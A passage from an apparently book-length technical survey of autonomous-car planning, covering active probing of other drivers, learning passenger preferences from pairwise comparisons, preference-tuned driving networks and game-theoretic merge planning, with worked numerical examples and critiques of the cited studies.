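A second nudge usually reveals less than the first. Once the driver has braked, another nudge has an expected gain of only 0.26 bits.

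### Paying for information

The planner adds the expected gain to the car's own reward, with b′ standing for the belief after the driver's reaction:

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R + λ × [H(b) − expected H(b′)]

The weight λ sets how many points of its own reward the car will give up for one bit of information about the driver's style. Sadigh chose λ by experiment. To score a plan, the planner works out the best response of a driver with each style, predicts how the car's belief would change after seeing that response, and averages the results over the styles. It uses the same gradient method as the leader-follower planner, with one inner optimisation for each style.

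Because the driver's style is hidden, the car faces a partially observable Markov decision process. If the car could solve this problem exactly, it would test the driver whenever doing so was worthwhile, without needing the information term. Dragan explains that such problems are intractable with continuous positions and controls, even when the dynamics are simpler. Here, predicting the next state also requires solving the driver's planning problem. In most earlier approximations, the robot planned with its current belief and updated it afterwards, so it learned from what it observed without choosing actions to learn more.

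The added term only approximates the exact solution, so the car can probe too little or too much. Suppose a nudge lowers the car's reward by 0.3 points and λ is 1 point per bit. The term adds 0.4 points for the information from the first nudge, so the car makes it. If the driver brakes, the term would add only 0.26 points for a second nudge, so the car stops nudging. It doesn't merge either, because it now puts the probability that he would brake for a merge at 77%, and merging is worthwhile only above 80%. An exact planner would nudge again, because if he braked a second time, the probability that he is attentive would rise to 95% and the expected reward from merging would be 1.7 points. The term also adds the same 0.4 points for a first nudge when the car has no reason to change lanes, so the car would nudge the driver needlessly.

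Sadigh and colleagues claim only to estimate the driver's state better than earlier methods, not to solve the full problem any better.

### Nudging, braking and inching forward

They tried the planner in three situations, in which it produced the following probes without any hand-written rule for them.

| Situation | Probe | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, neighbouring lanes | Car nudges into the driver's lane | Slows down or speeds up to avoid it | May hold speed and get closer |
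| Highway, car ahead in the same lane | Car brakes | Slows down and avoids a collision | Struggles to keep a safe distance |
| Intersection | Car inches forward | Slows down | Does not slow down |

For comparison, a passive car was rewarded for avoiding collisions but not for gaining information. It stayed in its lane on the highway, waited at the intersection, and updated its belief about the driver from what it observed. With simulated drivers who followed the model exactly, the active car's belief was more accurate in every situation. The passive car sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive, or the reverse.

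Sadigh adds a gentler test to find out whether a driver in the next lane wants to merge into the self-driving car's lane. The car slows down and shifts away from the driver, because a driver who wants to merge will then begin to move over. In the simulation, the driver completed the merge sooner, although the car's reward had no term for helping him.

### Eight drivers and a phone game

Sadigh and colleagues then recruited eight people aged 21 to 26, all licensed drivers with at least two years' experience. The participants drove in the same kind of simulator as those in the leader-follower study, and encountered both the active and the passive car. In some drives they had to watch the road and avoid collisions, and in others they played a game on a mobile phone. The researchers recorded the probability that the car assigned to the driver being attentive throughout each drive.

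That probability averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages pool the active and passive cars, so they show only that the estimates followed the drivers' actual state. The gap between the estimates for attentive and distracted drivers depended on whether the car was active or passive (F = 1444.8), which is the evidence for probing. In follow-up comparisons, the active car assigned "attentive" a higher probability than the passive car did when the driver was attentive, and a lower one when the driver was distracted (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The paper shows the size of the improvement only in graphs.

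The active car also used what it learned. When the driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply in front of him, or stopped at the intersection and backed up to make room.

As in the leader-follower study, the large F value probably comes from repeated measurements of the same few people. The car's task was also easy, because it considered only two driving styles and the researchers had told each participant to match one of them. The study measured how accurate the car's belief was, not whether the car then merged sooner or more safely.

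More recent simulator data support the premise that people react to how an automated car drives, though their reactions may not reveal a stable driving style. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) fitted control rules to human driving and found that the rules depended on the automated car's behaviour.

### Probing first and influencing afterwards

A car can also use the estimate to change what the driver does. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulate an automated car travelling at 20 metres per second, followed by a driver who would prefer 25. If the car only observes the driver settling at about its own speed, it infers that the driver prefers that speed. A driver who wanted 20 would behave much the same, and the car could distinguish the two only if it changed its speed.

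The car starts with 30 equally likely values for the driver's preferred speed. Its planner looks for actions likely to move its belief about that speed far from its current one, instead of maximising the expected fall in entropy. The car alternates five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, and its objective includes a safety term. After 50 seconds, the probing car's most probable value was 23.56 metres per second, while the estimate of a car that only watched had settled at 19.86.

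The car then tries to influence the driver. If its estimate is above a cutoff of, say, 23 metres per second, it slows down to block him near a wide gap in the inner lane, and he moves over. In the simulation, the driver's speed rose by 20%. The car that only watched would not have started the manoeuvre because its estimate was too low.

In another scenario, the car and the driver are in a lane that is about to end. The car estimates how large a gap the driver likes, changes lanes first and opens a gap of that size for him. After 70 seconds its estimate was about 48 metres with probing and 109 metres without. Gaps in recorded traffic at that speed average about 42 metres. With the smaller estimate, the car didn't have to hold up the traffic behind it as much, and the total control effort of the background vehicles fell by 38%.

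Wang, Lyu and Dolan present these results as a better experience for the drivers, but the simulated drivers were formulas with fixed preferences. A real person might dislike being blocked until they change lanes. The probing also took 50 to 70 seconds, and a car at the end of a ramp may have only a few seconds.

### Probing only when it helps

Newer planners try to value a probe by what the car can do with the answer. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes an explicit approach, which adds a reward for information as Sadigh did, from an implicit one. An implicit planner considers a tree of possible reactions, updates its belief about the driver along each branch, and plans the car's later actions from the updated belief. It has no separate reward for information, so a probe scores well only if the result would improve a later decision.

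In the merge example, such a planner could consider nudging once, nudging again if the driver brakes, and merging only if he brakes both times. He brakes both times with probability 42.5%, and merging is then worth 1.7 points, so the plan is worth about 0.7 points before accounting for the nudges. Subtracting 0.3 points for each nudge made leaves about 0.25 points, so the plan beats waiting. If the car had no use for the other lane, nudging would only lose it points.

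*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) applies this balance between learning and acting to motorway ramps. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives an example in which a car on the ramp and another on the main road approach the merging point at about the same time. The car on the ramp doesn't know whether the other driver is cautious or aggressive. After 0.8 seconds it accelerates to see how he responds, giving up some short-term performance. He yields, and the car's belief about him settles on "cautious".

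### The risk to the other driver

A probe makes another driver respond to a car that has moved into his way or braked in front of him. He has not agreed to this, and he bears part of the risk while the car's passenger gets most of the benefit. Sadigh and colleagues do not discuss consent, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people accept such actions and that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. They add that exploring safely will be crucial.

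One argument for probing is that human drivers do it too. The 2016 paper opens with a driver who edges towards the next lane to see how the driver there reacts. A nudge is also easier to reverse than a merge, so a car that must change lanes may impose less risk by testing the other driver first. This second argument is much weaker when the car could wait, and it doesn't apply to a car that nudges only because its objective rewards information.

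Distracted drivers are the hardest case because the car learns that a driver is distracted only when he fails to react to a nudge, and by then it is already moving into his path.

The first planner had little protection against this because it treated safety as one term in the car's reward, and a large enough λ could outweigh that term. Sadigh reports that even without the information term, the reward sometimes brought the car dangerously close to the human's vehicle and caused collisions.

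*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) proposes one limit, a cap on how bad the worst outcomes can be. Its method simulates 100 possible futures and requires the average penalty of the worst five, called the conditional value at risk, to stay below a threshold. In 500 simulated runs of each scenario, the car safely completed 96% of lane merges and 94% of intersection crossings, compared with 82% and 78% for the 2023 probing method. It also merged faster, in 2.0 seconds instead of 6.8, but left a smaller gap to the other vehicle, 7.6 metres instead of 9.5.

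Their simulated drivers reacted predictably to every probe, which favours any method that relies on reactions. Even so, the planner failed in some dense, fast traffic, where the car had little room for a useful probe, misjudged aggressive drivers and sometimes crashed. Chakravarty and colleagues say the cap keeps probes within human risk tolerance, but the engineers choose the threshold in advance, without asking the driver.

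Another proposal, *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026), requires the car to leave more room while it is unsure of a driver's style. It places drivers on a scale from cooperative to aggressive and lets V be the variance of the car's estimate of where a driver falls. The car's objective includes a penalty equal to a weight times (1 − clarity), where clarity is 1/(1 + V). The average safety margin in the worst 5% of predicted outcomes must also exceed a fixed minimum plus κ × V, where κ sets how much extra room uncertainty requires. Suppose κ is 2 metres and the car's observations reduce V from 1 to 0.25. Clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the extra margin shrinks from 2 metres to 0.5, and the car has less to gain from further probing.

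In 500 simulated runs per scenario, this planner completed 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of crossings, with collisions in 1.2% and 1.4% of runs. Their re-implementation of Sadigh's method completed 86.6% and 84.4%, with collisions in 3.0% and 3.2%. The nearest competitor, another planner that learns through its own actions, had only one more collision per 500 runs in each scenario. A further set of simulations removed parts of the new planner:

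| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margins | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probes without adaptive margins | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Probes with adaptive margins | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

The version with fixed margins learned the least about the driver, so it probably probed little or not at all. It was the slowest but had the fewest collisions. In these simulations, probing made the car faster and more successful than cautious driving did, but not safer for the other driver.

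The adaptive margin is also a soft limit, because the planner can violate it and take a penalty. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu also prove that seeking information can worsen the car's own objective by at most the information weight times (1 − clarity), apart from solver error. But that objective scores only speed, control effort, progress and safety margins, with no term for the braking or delay that a probe causes the other driver.

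## Learning how the passenger wants the car to drive

A car can learn another driver's style only from how he reacts, but it can ask its passenger, who is its principal, what she wants.

Sadigh points out that people can show a car how they drive but not how they want it to drive, and that they struggle to give a manoeuvre a precise score. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore ask a person which of two short drives she prefers. The learning is "active" because the algorithm chooses each question based on her earlier answers.

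### One comparison

The two drives begin in the same situation, and the other car moves the same way in both, so they differ only in what the passenger's car does. Sadigh adds up each feature over the whole drive, which gives a list of totals Φ. With reward weights w, the drive's reward is the weighted sum w · Φ, and the passenger usually picks the drive that scores higher:

P(picks A | w) = exp(w · Φ(A)) / [exp(w · Φ(A)) + exp(w · Φ(B))]

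This is the noisily rational formula for a choice between two options. After each answer, the car uses it to update the probability of every w.

Suppose the features are speed and clearance to other cars. The passenger is either hurried, with weights (2, 1), or cautious, with weights (1, 2), and the car initially assigns each a probability of 50%. It shows her a fast drive that passes close to other cars, with totals (1, 0), and a slow one that keeps its distance, with totals (0, 1). The fast drive is worth 2 points to a hurried passenger and the slow one 1 point, so she picks the fast one 73% of the time. A cautious passenger picks it 27% of the time. If the passenger picks the fast drive, the car raises its probability that she is hurried from 50% to 73%.

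Now suppose one drive is better on both counts, with totals (1, 1), and the other has (0, 0). Both possible passengers value the first at 3 points and the second at 0, and pick the first 95% of the time, so her answer leaves the belief at 50/50.

Sadigh limits w to a length of at most one, because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change which drive a person prefers. But it does change how reliably she picks that drive. If the hurried and cautious weights are scaled down to length one, the first comparison moves the belief only to 61/39. The limit is therefore in effect an assumption about how noisy passengers' choices are, and its effect depends on the units the engineers use to measure the features.

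### Which question to ask next

At the start, the algorithm treats every w within the limit as equally likely. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of possible weights from the current belief.
2. Search for a starting situation, a path for the other car and two drives whose comparison would remove the most belief.
3. Show the person the two drives and record her choice.
4. Reduce the belief in weights that fit the choice badly.

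"Removing belief" means the drop in the car's total belief when it multiplies that belief by the probability of the answer and doesn't rescale it. Sadigh calls this drop the volume removed. The car can't know the answer in advance, so it scores each question by the smaller of the two possible drops.

This score rules out comparing (1, 1) with (0, 0), because the expected answer would remove only 5% of the belief. But the score fails when a drive is compared with itself. Every passenger then answers at random, so either answer removes half the belief, which is the highest possible score. The belief keeps the same shape, so the car has learned nothing.

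In practice Sadigh replaces the probability with a simpler factor, the smaller of 1 and exp(±w · [Φ(A) − Φ(B)]), where the sign is plus if the person picks A and minus if they pick B. The factor is 1 for weights that agree with the answer and less than 1 for the others. She introduces it to speed up the sampling, but using it in the search for questions would also fix the flaw. So would choosing questions by the expected fall in entropy, which is how Sadigh's probing car chooses its nudges.

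| Drives compared | Belief if she picks the first | Volume removed, choice formula | Volume removed, simpler factor | Expected fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 73/27 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 bits |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 88/12 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 bits |
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 50/50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and itself | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm is greedy, so it picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. Sadigh proves that, on average, it removes at least a share 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For a share of 95%, the factor is about three, so 30 questions would do nearly as well as the best 10. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question removes less volume the more questions came before it.

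The theorem assumes the choice formula, though. Under that formula, a car that kept comparing each drive with itself would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also ignores errors from sampling and from searches that get stuck. Sadigh says one can't make strict claims about convergence in general. The evidence that the algorithm finds the right weights comes from her experiments.

### Simulated answers and real ones

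Sadigh and her co-authors first tested the algorithm on a simulated person whose true weights they knew. They kept the five features of the leader-follower planner, such as lane position and closeness to the other car. To measure success, they averaged the cosine of the angle between the true weights and each set of weights the algorithm considered possible. The average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when every possible set points the same way as the true weights.

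One rival method picked situations at random and showed the best drives for two sets of weights drawn from the current belief. Another actively chose questions from a fixed collection instead of composing them. The full algorithm came closer to the true weights than either (t(1999) = 122.4 against random situations and 35.4 against the fixed collection, p < 0.0001 for both). After 200 questions, its belief was close to the true weights. Researchers can repeat simulations as many times as they like, so we can learn little from the p-values about how many questions the algorithm would save a passenger.

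Composing questions worked better than searching a fixed collection of them only because each question had to be a pair of drives that a car could physically perform. When the researchers let the algorithms choose any difference in features, without requiring a pair of drives to produce it, the two methods worked equally well.

Few passengers would answer 200 questions before a trip, so Sadigh asked each participant in a usability study only ten. The learning started from a reference belief about driving preferences instead of a blank one. Participants then rated drives on a seven-point scale. Some drives followed the weights learned from their answers, and others followed slightly or heavily altered weights. Participants preferred the drives based on the learned weights, which suggests ten answers were enough to reach a sensible driving style.

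But most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can personalise a car. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limited features and the simulator. The shared starting belief may also have contributed, since ten noisy answers can change it only a limited amount.

### Asking for the reason as well

A comparison yields little information, at most one bit and usually much less. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu (2019) notes that learning the reward as a deep neural network can take more than 1,000 comparisons. She proposes a follow-up question asking which feature mattered most to the choice. She expects people to find such questions natural because, in earlier research she cites, most of the questions people asked while learning a task were about features.

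The follow-up question can make a comparison informative when the choice alone is not. Both the hurried and the cautious passenger prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0), but speed contributes 2 of the 3 points for the hurried one and only 1 for the cautious one. If passengers name the larger contribution with the same noise as before, the hurried one names speed 73% of the time and the cautious one 27%. An answer of "speed" therefore moves the belief to 73/27 in favor of the hurried passenger.

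*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) treats the answers to the comparison and the follow-up question as noisy evidence about the same weights. Combining the two questions led to faster learning than comparisons alone in simulation. In a laboratory study of driving style, participants preferred the car trained with the combined questions. The advantage shrank in Basu's simulations when answers to the follow-up were less reliable than the model assumed. Letting people skip the follow-up when they were unsure improved learning, but surprisingly, learning got worse when she also built the skipping into the model.

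### Most people want a calmer driver than themselves

Sadigh avoided demonstrations because people may not want a car to drive as they do. Basu and her colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, and she describes the study again in her thesis.

Participants practised in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen until they felt they were driving normally. They then drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway between two cars or turning left across traffic. In a second session they rode as passengers through six of the tasks, which Basu grouped into four tests. An automated car performed each test in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the participant's own and another participant's. Participants did not know that one of the styles was their own, and Basu avoided the phrase "driving style"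 throughout.

Participants rated each ride for comfort, safety, suitability for everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Basu also used measured features, such as the distance from other cars, to score how defensive each style was.

Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and to think that the style they preferred was their own. The style they believed was theirs correlated with the one they chose, but hardly at all with how they had actually driven.

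A car that learns its passenger's wishes from her driving can therefore learn the wrong ones. Suppose she drives like the hurried type but wants to be driven like the cautious type. If each recorded manoeuvre is as informative as the comparison above, three of them raise the probability the car assigns to "hurried" to 95%. More recordings make the car more certain of the wrong answer, because its model assumes that she drives the way she wants to be driven. A menu option labelled "drive like me" wouldn't help either, since she would probably choose it expecting a calmer ride than her own driving gives.

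The study was limited because participants felt no real braking or cornering, and "defensive" covers only one aspect of driving style. In the test where a slow car ahead forced a lane change, the aggressive and defensive cars differed by only about 0.5 on Basu's scale, compared with at least 2.2 in the other three tests. Passengers might also want extra caution from an unfamiliar machine but stop wanting it after a month. Still, Basu had reason to expect the result, because earlier research had found that people prefer lower speeds when someone else controls the car.

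Asking the passenger to compare drives avoids the error because the questions are about the ride itself. A weaker version of it remains if she watches the drives on a screen, since she may like the same drive less when she feels the braking.

### Preferences that change along the way

All these methods assume that the passenger's weights stay fixed. Basu gives an example in which they change. A passenger first wants her car to let another vehicle merge, but then the other vehicle's behavior frustrates her, and she wants her car to speed up and overtake. If the car compares only single short drives, it records one preference for cooperation and one for aggression and treats the contradiction as noise.

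Basu, Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık replaced the single comparison with a series of connected ones that follow an encounter as it develops. The car learns two sets of weights and a rule for when the passenger switches between them. In simulation, the method recovered both sets, even with noisy answers.

The method worked less clearly with people. Participants gave high ratings to drives based on their learned weights and the lowest ratings to drives based on random ones, but the two sets of weights learned for each person did not differ significantly. Perhaps their preferences didn't change much, or the encounters were too mild to change them. Participants varied widely in how much they cared about staying in the middle of the lane and away from the road's edge, but were very similar on speed and collision avoidance. If this holds more generally, a car may need to personalise less than the contrast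 between hurried and cautious passengers suggests.

### Showing the passenger what the car has learned

A passenger who knows what the car is trying to do can correct it more easily and will be less alarmed when it brakes hard to merge behind someone. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) reverses the roles of inverse reinforcement learning. The person infers the car's reward weights from its driving, and the car chooses which situations to show her.

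The choice of situation matters because many drives don't show which driving style the passenger prefers. On an empty motorway, an aggressive car and a defensive one both keep to their lane at the speed limit. They behave differently when another car is in the way of a merge.

To pick good examples, the car needs a model of how people draw conclusions from them. An ideal observer would rule out any weights under which the drive she saw was not exactly optimal, so a single example was enough for her, because every wrong set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. Real people can't see such small differences. In the model that worked best, a person rules out a set of weights only if the best path under those weights is, on average, more than a certain distance from the path she saw.

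Huang and colleagues drew their examples from 21,216 simulated situations on a three-lane highway and tested the models on people recruited online. After watching the examples, each participant saw six new situations and, for each, picked which of four possible paths they thought matched the car's style. They also said how confident they were, and confident wrong answers were penalized more than hesitant ones.

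Of 191 participants in the first study, 161 passed an attention check. Those who saw examples chosen with the best model did better than those who saw the ideal observer's single example (p = 0.025). But the researchers chose that model by comparing five on the same data, which biases the result in its favour. Participants who saw its examples also did not do significantly better than those who saw eight situations chosen without any model of the observer (p = 0.23).

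The answers showed that people who had seen the car merge in front of someone, and never behind, tended to conclude that it always merges in front. They did worse on cases where it merges behind than people who had seen no merges at all. Huang and colleagues therefore added examples until the set covered every strategy the car might use, such as merging ahead and merging behind. With this addition, their method beat the unselected situations, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). They acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of comparisons they ran, and the result would probably not be significant after correction.

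The finding about missing cases is more useful to an engineer than the final p-value. It suggests that people remember what a car did in a type of situation at least as much as they infer the trade-off behind it. A short introductory ride with only assertive merges could leave a passenger with a less accurate idea of how the car drives than no ride.

### Tuning large driving models

The methods described so far learn a few weights for features that engineers have chosen. More recent systems start from a large neural network that already produces whole drives, and use human preferences to adjust which drives it produces. Engineers don't have to choose features such as clearance in advance.

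*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents one such system, TrajHF. Its network generates several possible trajectories for each scene. Training assigns each trajectory a reward and uses the whole group of rewards to shift the network towards the better ones. Human preference data guide the training. After tuning, the network drove more aggressively, measured against those data, while still meeting the main constraints on safe planning. A later version of the paper, *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the result more broadly, as a closer match to distinct driving styles in the data.

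The first version also reports a score of 93.95 out of 100 on NavSim, a benchmark for planned trajectories, but credits it to the network's design, not the human feedback. According to a project page from Carnegie Mellon University, a collision or leaving the road lowers the score sharply, and the rest depends on progress, time to collision and comfort. The same project found that most human driving in NavSim scores very high. A hurried driver and a cautious one could therefore both score well, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the car suits its passenger.

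Changing a network's driving style on demand is an advance on Sadigh's usability study, where most participants ended up with cars that drove in much the same way. Whether a passenger would like the new style is a separate question. Given Basu's study, it matters whether the people who supplied the preferences were judging how they would drive or how they would like to be driven.

PrefDrive, from the Tsukada Lab at the University of Tokyo, uses direct preference optimisation, a technique developed for chatbots, to tune a driving system based on a large language model. Each training example pairs a preferred response to a situation with a rejected one, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other.

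The technique uses the same choice formula as Sadigh's comparisons, but it calculates the reward from how much tuning changes the network's probabilities instead of writing it as a set of weights. Suppose the original network brakes gently 40% of the time and hard 60% of the time, and tuning reverses these figures. Gentle braking is then 1.5 times as probable as before, and hard braking two thirds as probable. With a scale factor of 1, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 2.25 (1.5 divided by two thirds), or about 0.81. By the choice formula, a judge with that reward would prefer gentle braking 69% of the time. If the judges in the data prefer it more often than that, further training makes gentle braking more probable still.

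PrefDrive's preferences include safe distances, smooth acceleration and obedience to traffic rules. The aim is a car that drives like a skilled human, and nearly every passenger would make the same choices, much as they would between (1, 1) and (0, 0) in the earlier example. Such comparisons are useful for teaching a network to drive better, but they can't distinguish one passenger's preferences from another's.

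### A belief or a fixed reward

Of these methods, Sadigh's and Basu's come closest to the assistance game, because they keep a belief about what the passenger wants. In the usability study, Sadigh's car still drove using the average reward weights under that belief. This loses nothing for a single drive, because a drive's expected reward equals its reward under those average weights. The full belief is useful when the car can learn more, because the car can use it to work out which questions are still worth asking.

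Huang and colleagues describe a car with one fixed reward, which only the passenger is uncertain about. TrajHF and PrefDrive also fix a reward during training. TrajHF's network generates a range of trajectories, but that range does not represent a belief about which of them the passenger would want.

The difference would matter the first time a passenger objects. Suppose the car believes there is a 73% chance that she is hurried and a 27% chance that she is cautious, and she tells it to leave more room. If a cautious passenger would say this 73% of the time and a hurried one 27%, the belief returns to 50/50, and the car has a reason to drive differently on the next stretch. A network with a fixed reward can obey the instruction, but it will keep rating close passes as highly as before until someone retrains it. Dragan makes the related safety point that a robot that treats orders as information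 about what a person wants has a provable incentive to accept oversight, instead of working around it to pursue a mistaken objective.

Even a perfectly learned preference would reflect only what the passenger wants. When she chooses the faster drive with less clearance, she also decides how much room the car leaves other drivers, and none of these methods collects their preferences.

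## Planning when the other driver also responds strategically

A driver who sees a car preparing to merge may speed up and close the gap, expecting the car to abandon the merge. The leader-follower planner can't predict this because it assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and accommodates it. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) instead models the next few seconds as a feedback game, in which both the car and the driver see the current state at every step and can adjust their actions.

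### What a fixed plan leaves out

In the merge example, the car gains 5 points by merging if the driver brakes and loses 20 if he doesn't. The driver loses 2 points by braking and 10 in a near miss. Now suppose the merge is one step away and the driver can close the gap first, which loses him 1 point. Until then, the car can either hold its speed or lose 1 point by pulling ahead, which raises the driver's loss from closing the gap to 4 points.

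The leader-follower planner evaluates the plan "hold speed, then merge" as if the car were committed to it. The other driver would then lose 1 point by closing the gap and another 10 when the car merged anyway, so the planner predicts that he will leave the gap open. It values this plan at 5 points and pulling ahead at 4, so the car holds its speed.

But the car would not merge into a closed gap. A driver who realises this compares 1 point for closing the gap with 2 for braking later, and closes it, so the car gets nothing. Replanning stops the car from merging into him, but by then it has lost the chance to pull ahead.

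In the feedback game, the car works out the other driver's later options before it makes its first move. If it pulls ahead, the other driver loses 4 points by closing the gap but only 2 by letting the car in, so he lets it in and the car gains 4 points overall.

Fisac and colleagues keep the fixed-plan assumption only for the next half-second, when a driver can plausibly predict what the car will do. They use the feedback game for the five seconds after that.

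### Why the game needs a simpler road

A computer can solve a feedback game by working backwards from the last step, a method called dynamic programming, but it needs a value for every state the game could reach. Suppose four variables describe a car (its position along the road, position across the road, speed and heading) and each has 30 grid points. One car then has 30⁴, or 810,000, possible states, and two cars together have 30⁸, or about 656 billion. At four bytes per number, a single table of values needs about 3 megabytes for one car and 2.6 terabytes for two. A third car would multiply the number of states by 810,000 again.

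Fisac and colleagues split the problem into two levels. The tactical planner uses all eight variables and detailed vehicle physics, but looks ahead only 0.5 seconds, in 0.1-second steps. The strategic planner looks ahead 5 seconds, in 0.5-second steps, and uses a much simpler description of the road. It assumes that the human drives at about 30 metres per second, that both vehicles point along the road, and that they can reach any permitted sideways speed within one step.

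One version of the strategic game keeps only three variables: the distance between the vehicles along the road, their relative speed and the car's position across the road. It assumes the human stays in the left lane, and its grid has 101 × 17 × 43, or 73,831, states. The other version adds the human's position across the road and has 75 × 12 × 12 × 21, or 226,800, states.

### Solving it backwards

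The strategic planner starts at the last step, after which all values are zero. For every state on the grid, it does the following:

1. For each action the car could take, score each possible reaction of the driver by his immediate reward plus the value to him of the state that follows.
2. Turn these scores into probabilities with the noisily rational formula.
3. Average the car's own immediate reward and later value over the reactions.
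4. Record the car's best action and the resulting values for both sides.

The algorithm then moves back one step and repeats the procedure, using the values it just recorded. The driver reacts to the car's current action, not to a plan for the whole horizon. The car therefore still leads and the driver follows within each step, which makes this a feedback Stackelberg game.

In the two-step merge, with a rationality coefficient β of 1, the driver leaves the gap open 27% of the time if the car holds its speed and 88% of the time if it pulls ahead. Holding speed is worth about 1.3 points and pulling ahead about 3.4. With β = 0.1, merging loses points on average even when the gap is open, so the car stays in its lane. Fisac and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an overtaking manoeuvre, where the car overtook at β = 1 and stayed behind the human when β was below 0.3.

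The car never carries out the actions from the simplified game. It uses only their value, V, as a reward for where a detailed plan ends:

score of a plan = reward over the next 0.5 s + V(state at the end)

A plan that leaves the car slightly ahead of the other driver can now score higher than one that leaves them level, even though both plans end before the merge. Because the strategic planner computes V over the whole grid, V can also guide the tactical planner away from a plan that is better only than similar plans.

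### Three manoeuvres against a simulated driver

Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway. Both drivers' rewards favoured safety, progress and the left lane. The car's target speed was slightly higher than the human's, and its reward also favoured being ahead of the human. The baseline was the tactical planner without V.

| Manoeuvre | Tactical planner alone | With V, human assumed to stay in the left lane | With V, human may change lanes |
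|---|---|---|---|
| Merge from ahead of the human | Merges slowly | Merges quickly | Merges quickly |
| Merge from behind the human | Overtakes but does not merge | Overtakes and merges | Overtakes and merges |
| Overtake from behind in the same lane | Accelerates, then brakes and stays behind | Passes on the right and returns to the left lane | Closes up behind the human, and passes on the right if he does not move over |

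The last entry shows what a feedback game adds. The car approaches the human because it predicts that he will change lanes, but it also has a response ready in case he doesn't. Fisac and colleagues call this "tailgating". In the same manoeuvre, the version that assumed he would stay in his lane reached 39.94 m/s (144 km/h), almost 5 m/s above its target speed. The researchers rightly point out that a car's aggressiveness depends on its objective, which could include comfort and the safety of others. But they defined success as getting in front of the human, and the objective they tested rewarded doing so.

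Fisac and colleagues tested whether the car only needed to look further ahead by extending the tactical planner's horizon to 2 seconds and starting its search from several different paths. The extended planner was too slow for real-time use and still failed to overtake. Behind a human who kept to 24 metres per second, it repeatedly predicted that he would accelerate as hard as he could, and then had to brake abruptly. They conclude that the assumption about what the driver knows matters, as well as the length of the horizon. The comparison supports this but doesn't settle it, because 2 seconds is still much shorter than the strategic game's 5-second horizon.

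For the baseline in the table, Fisac and colleagues used the 2016 leader-follower planner but left out the term that measures how a change in the car's plan would shift the driver's response. When they put it back, both versions of the hierarchical car tried to merge before they had passed the human driver, and hit him. A good long-term value did not prevent these collisions, which came from a bad assumption about the next half-second.

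The study had no human participants. The simulated driver was a simple trajectory optimiser that correctly predicted what the car would do in the next half-second, and the results are individual demonstrations, not success rates over many runs. Fisac and colleagues describe the planner as real-time but report no computing times. They solved the strategic game in advance and stored V in a table. A car on real roads would need such tables for many kinds of situations. They expect parallel hardware to let the car solve the game while driving.

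### Do drivers play this game?

One of Dragan's objections to modelling people as players of the full game is that it is intractable. Simplifying the road makes the game tractable, but only for two vehicles. Her objections about how people decide and about multiple equilibria still apply.

Fisac and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume drivers think about the next few seconds of an interaction without working out the detailed physics. The noisily rational formula allows for departures from this model, but it handles random lapses better than systematic ones. For example, a driver who never considers that the car might give up will leave the gap open every time, while the formula predicts that he will usually close it. Other researchers have modelled drivers who reason only a limited number of steps.

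The objection about equilibria applies even to the original one-step merge. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In one equilibrium, the car merges and the driver brakes. The driver loses 2 points by braking but would lose 10 by holding his speed, and the car gains 5 points by merging but would get 0 by waiting. In another, the car waits and the driver holds his speed. The car would lose 20 points by merging, and the driver would lose 2 by braking, with no benefit. If the car acts on the first equilibrium and the driver on the second, the car merges while he holds his speed, which is the worst outcome for both.

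Fisac and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by having the car move first at every step. The driver's reaction probabilities then follow from the formula, and the backward calculation gives one answer, apart from ties. But the order of moves also determines who yields. In the one-step merge, the car merges and the driver brakes when the car leads. If the driver led, he would hold his speed and the car would wait. In real traffic, the driver may not accept the car as leader.

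### Solving the game without a grid

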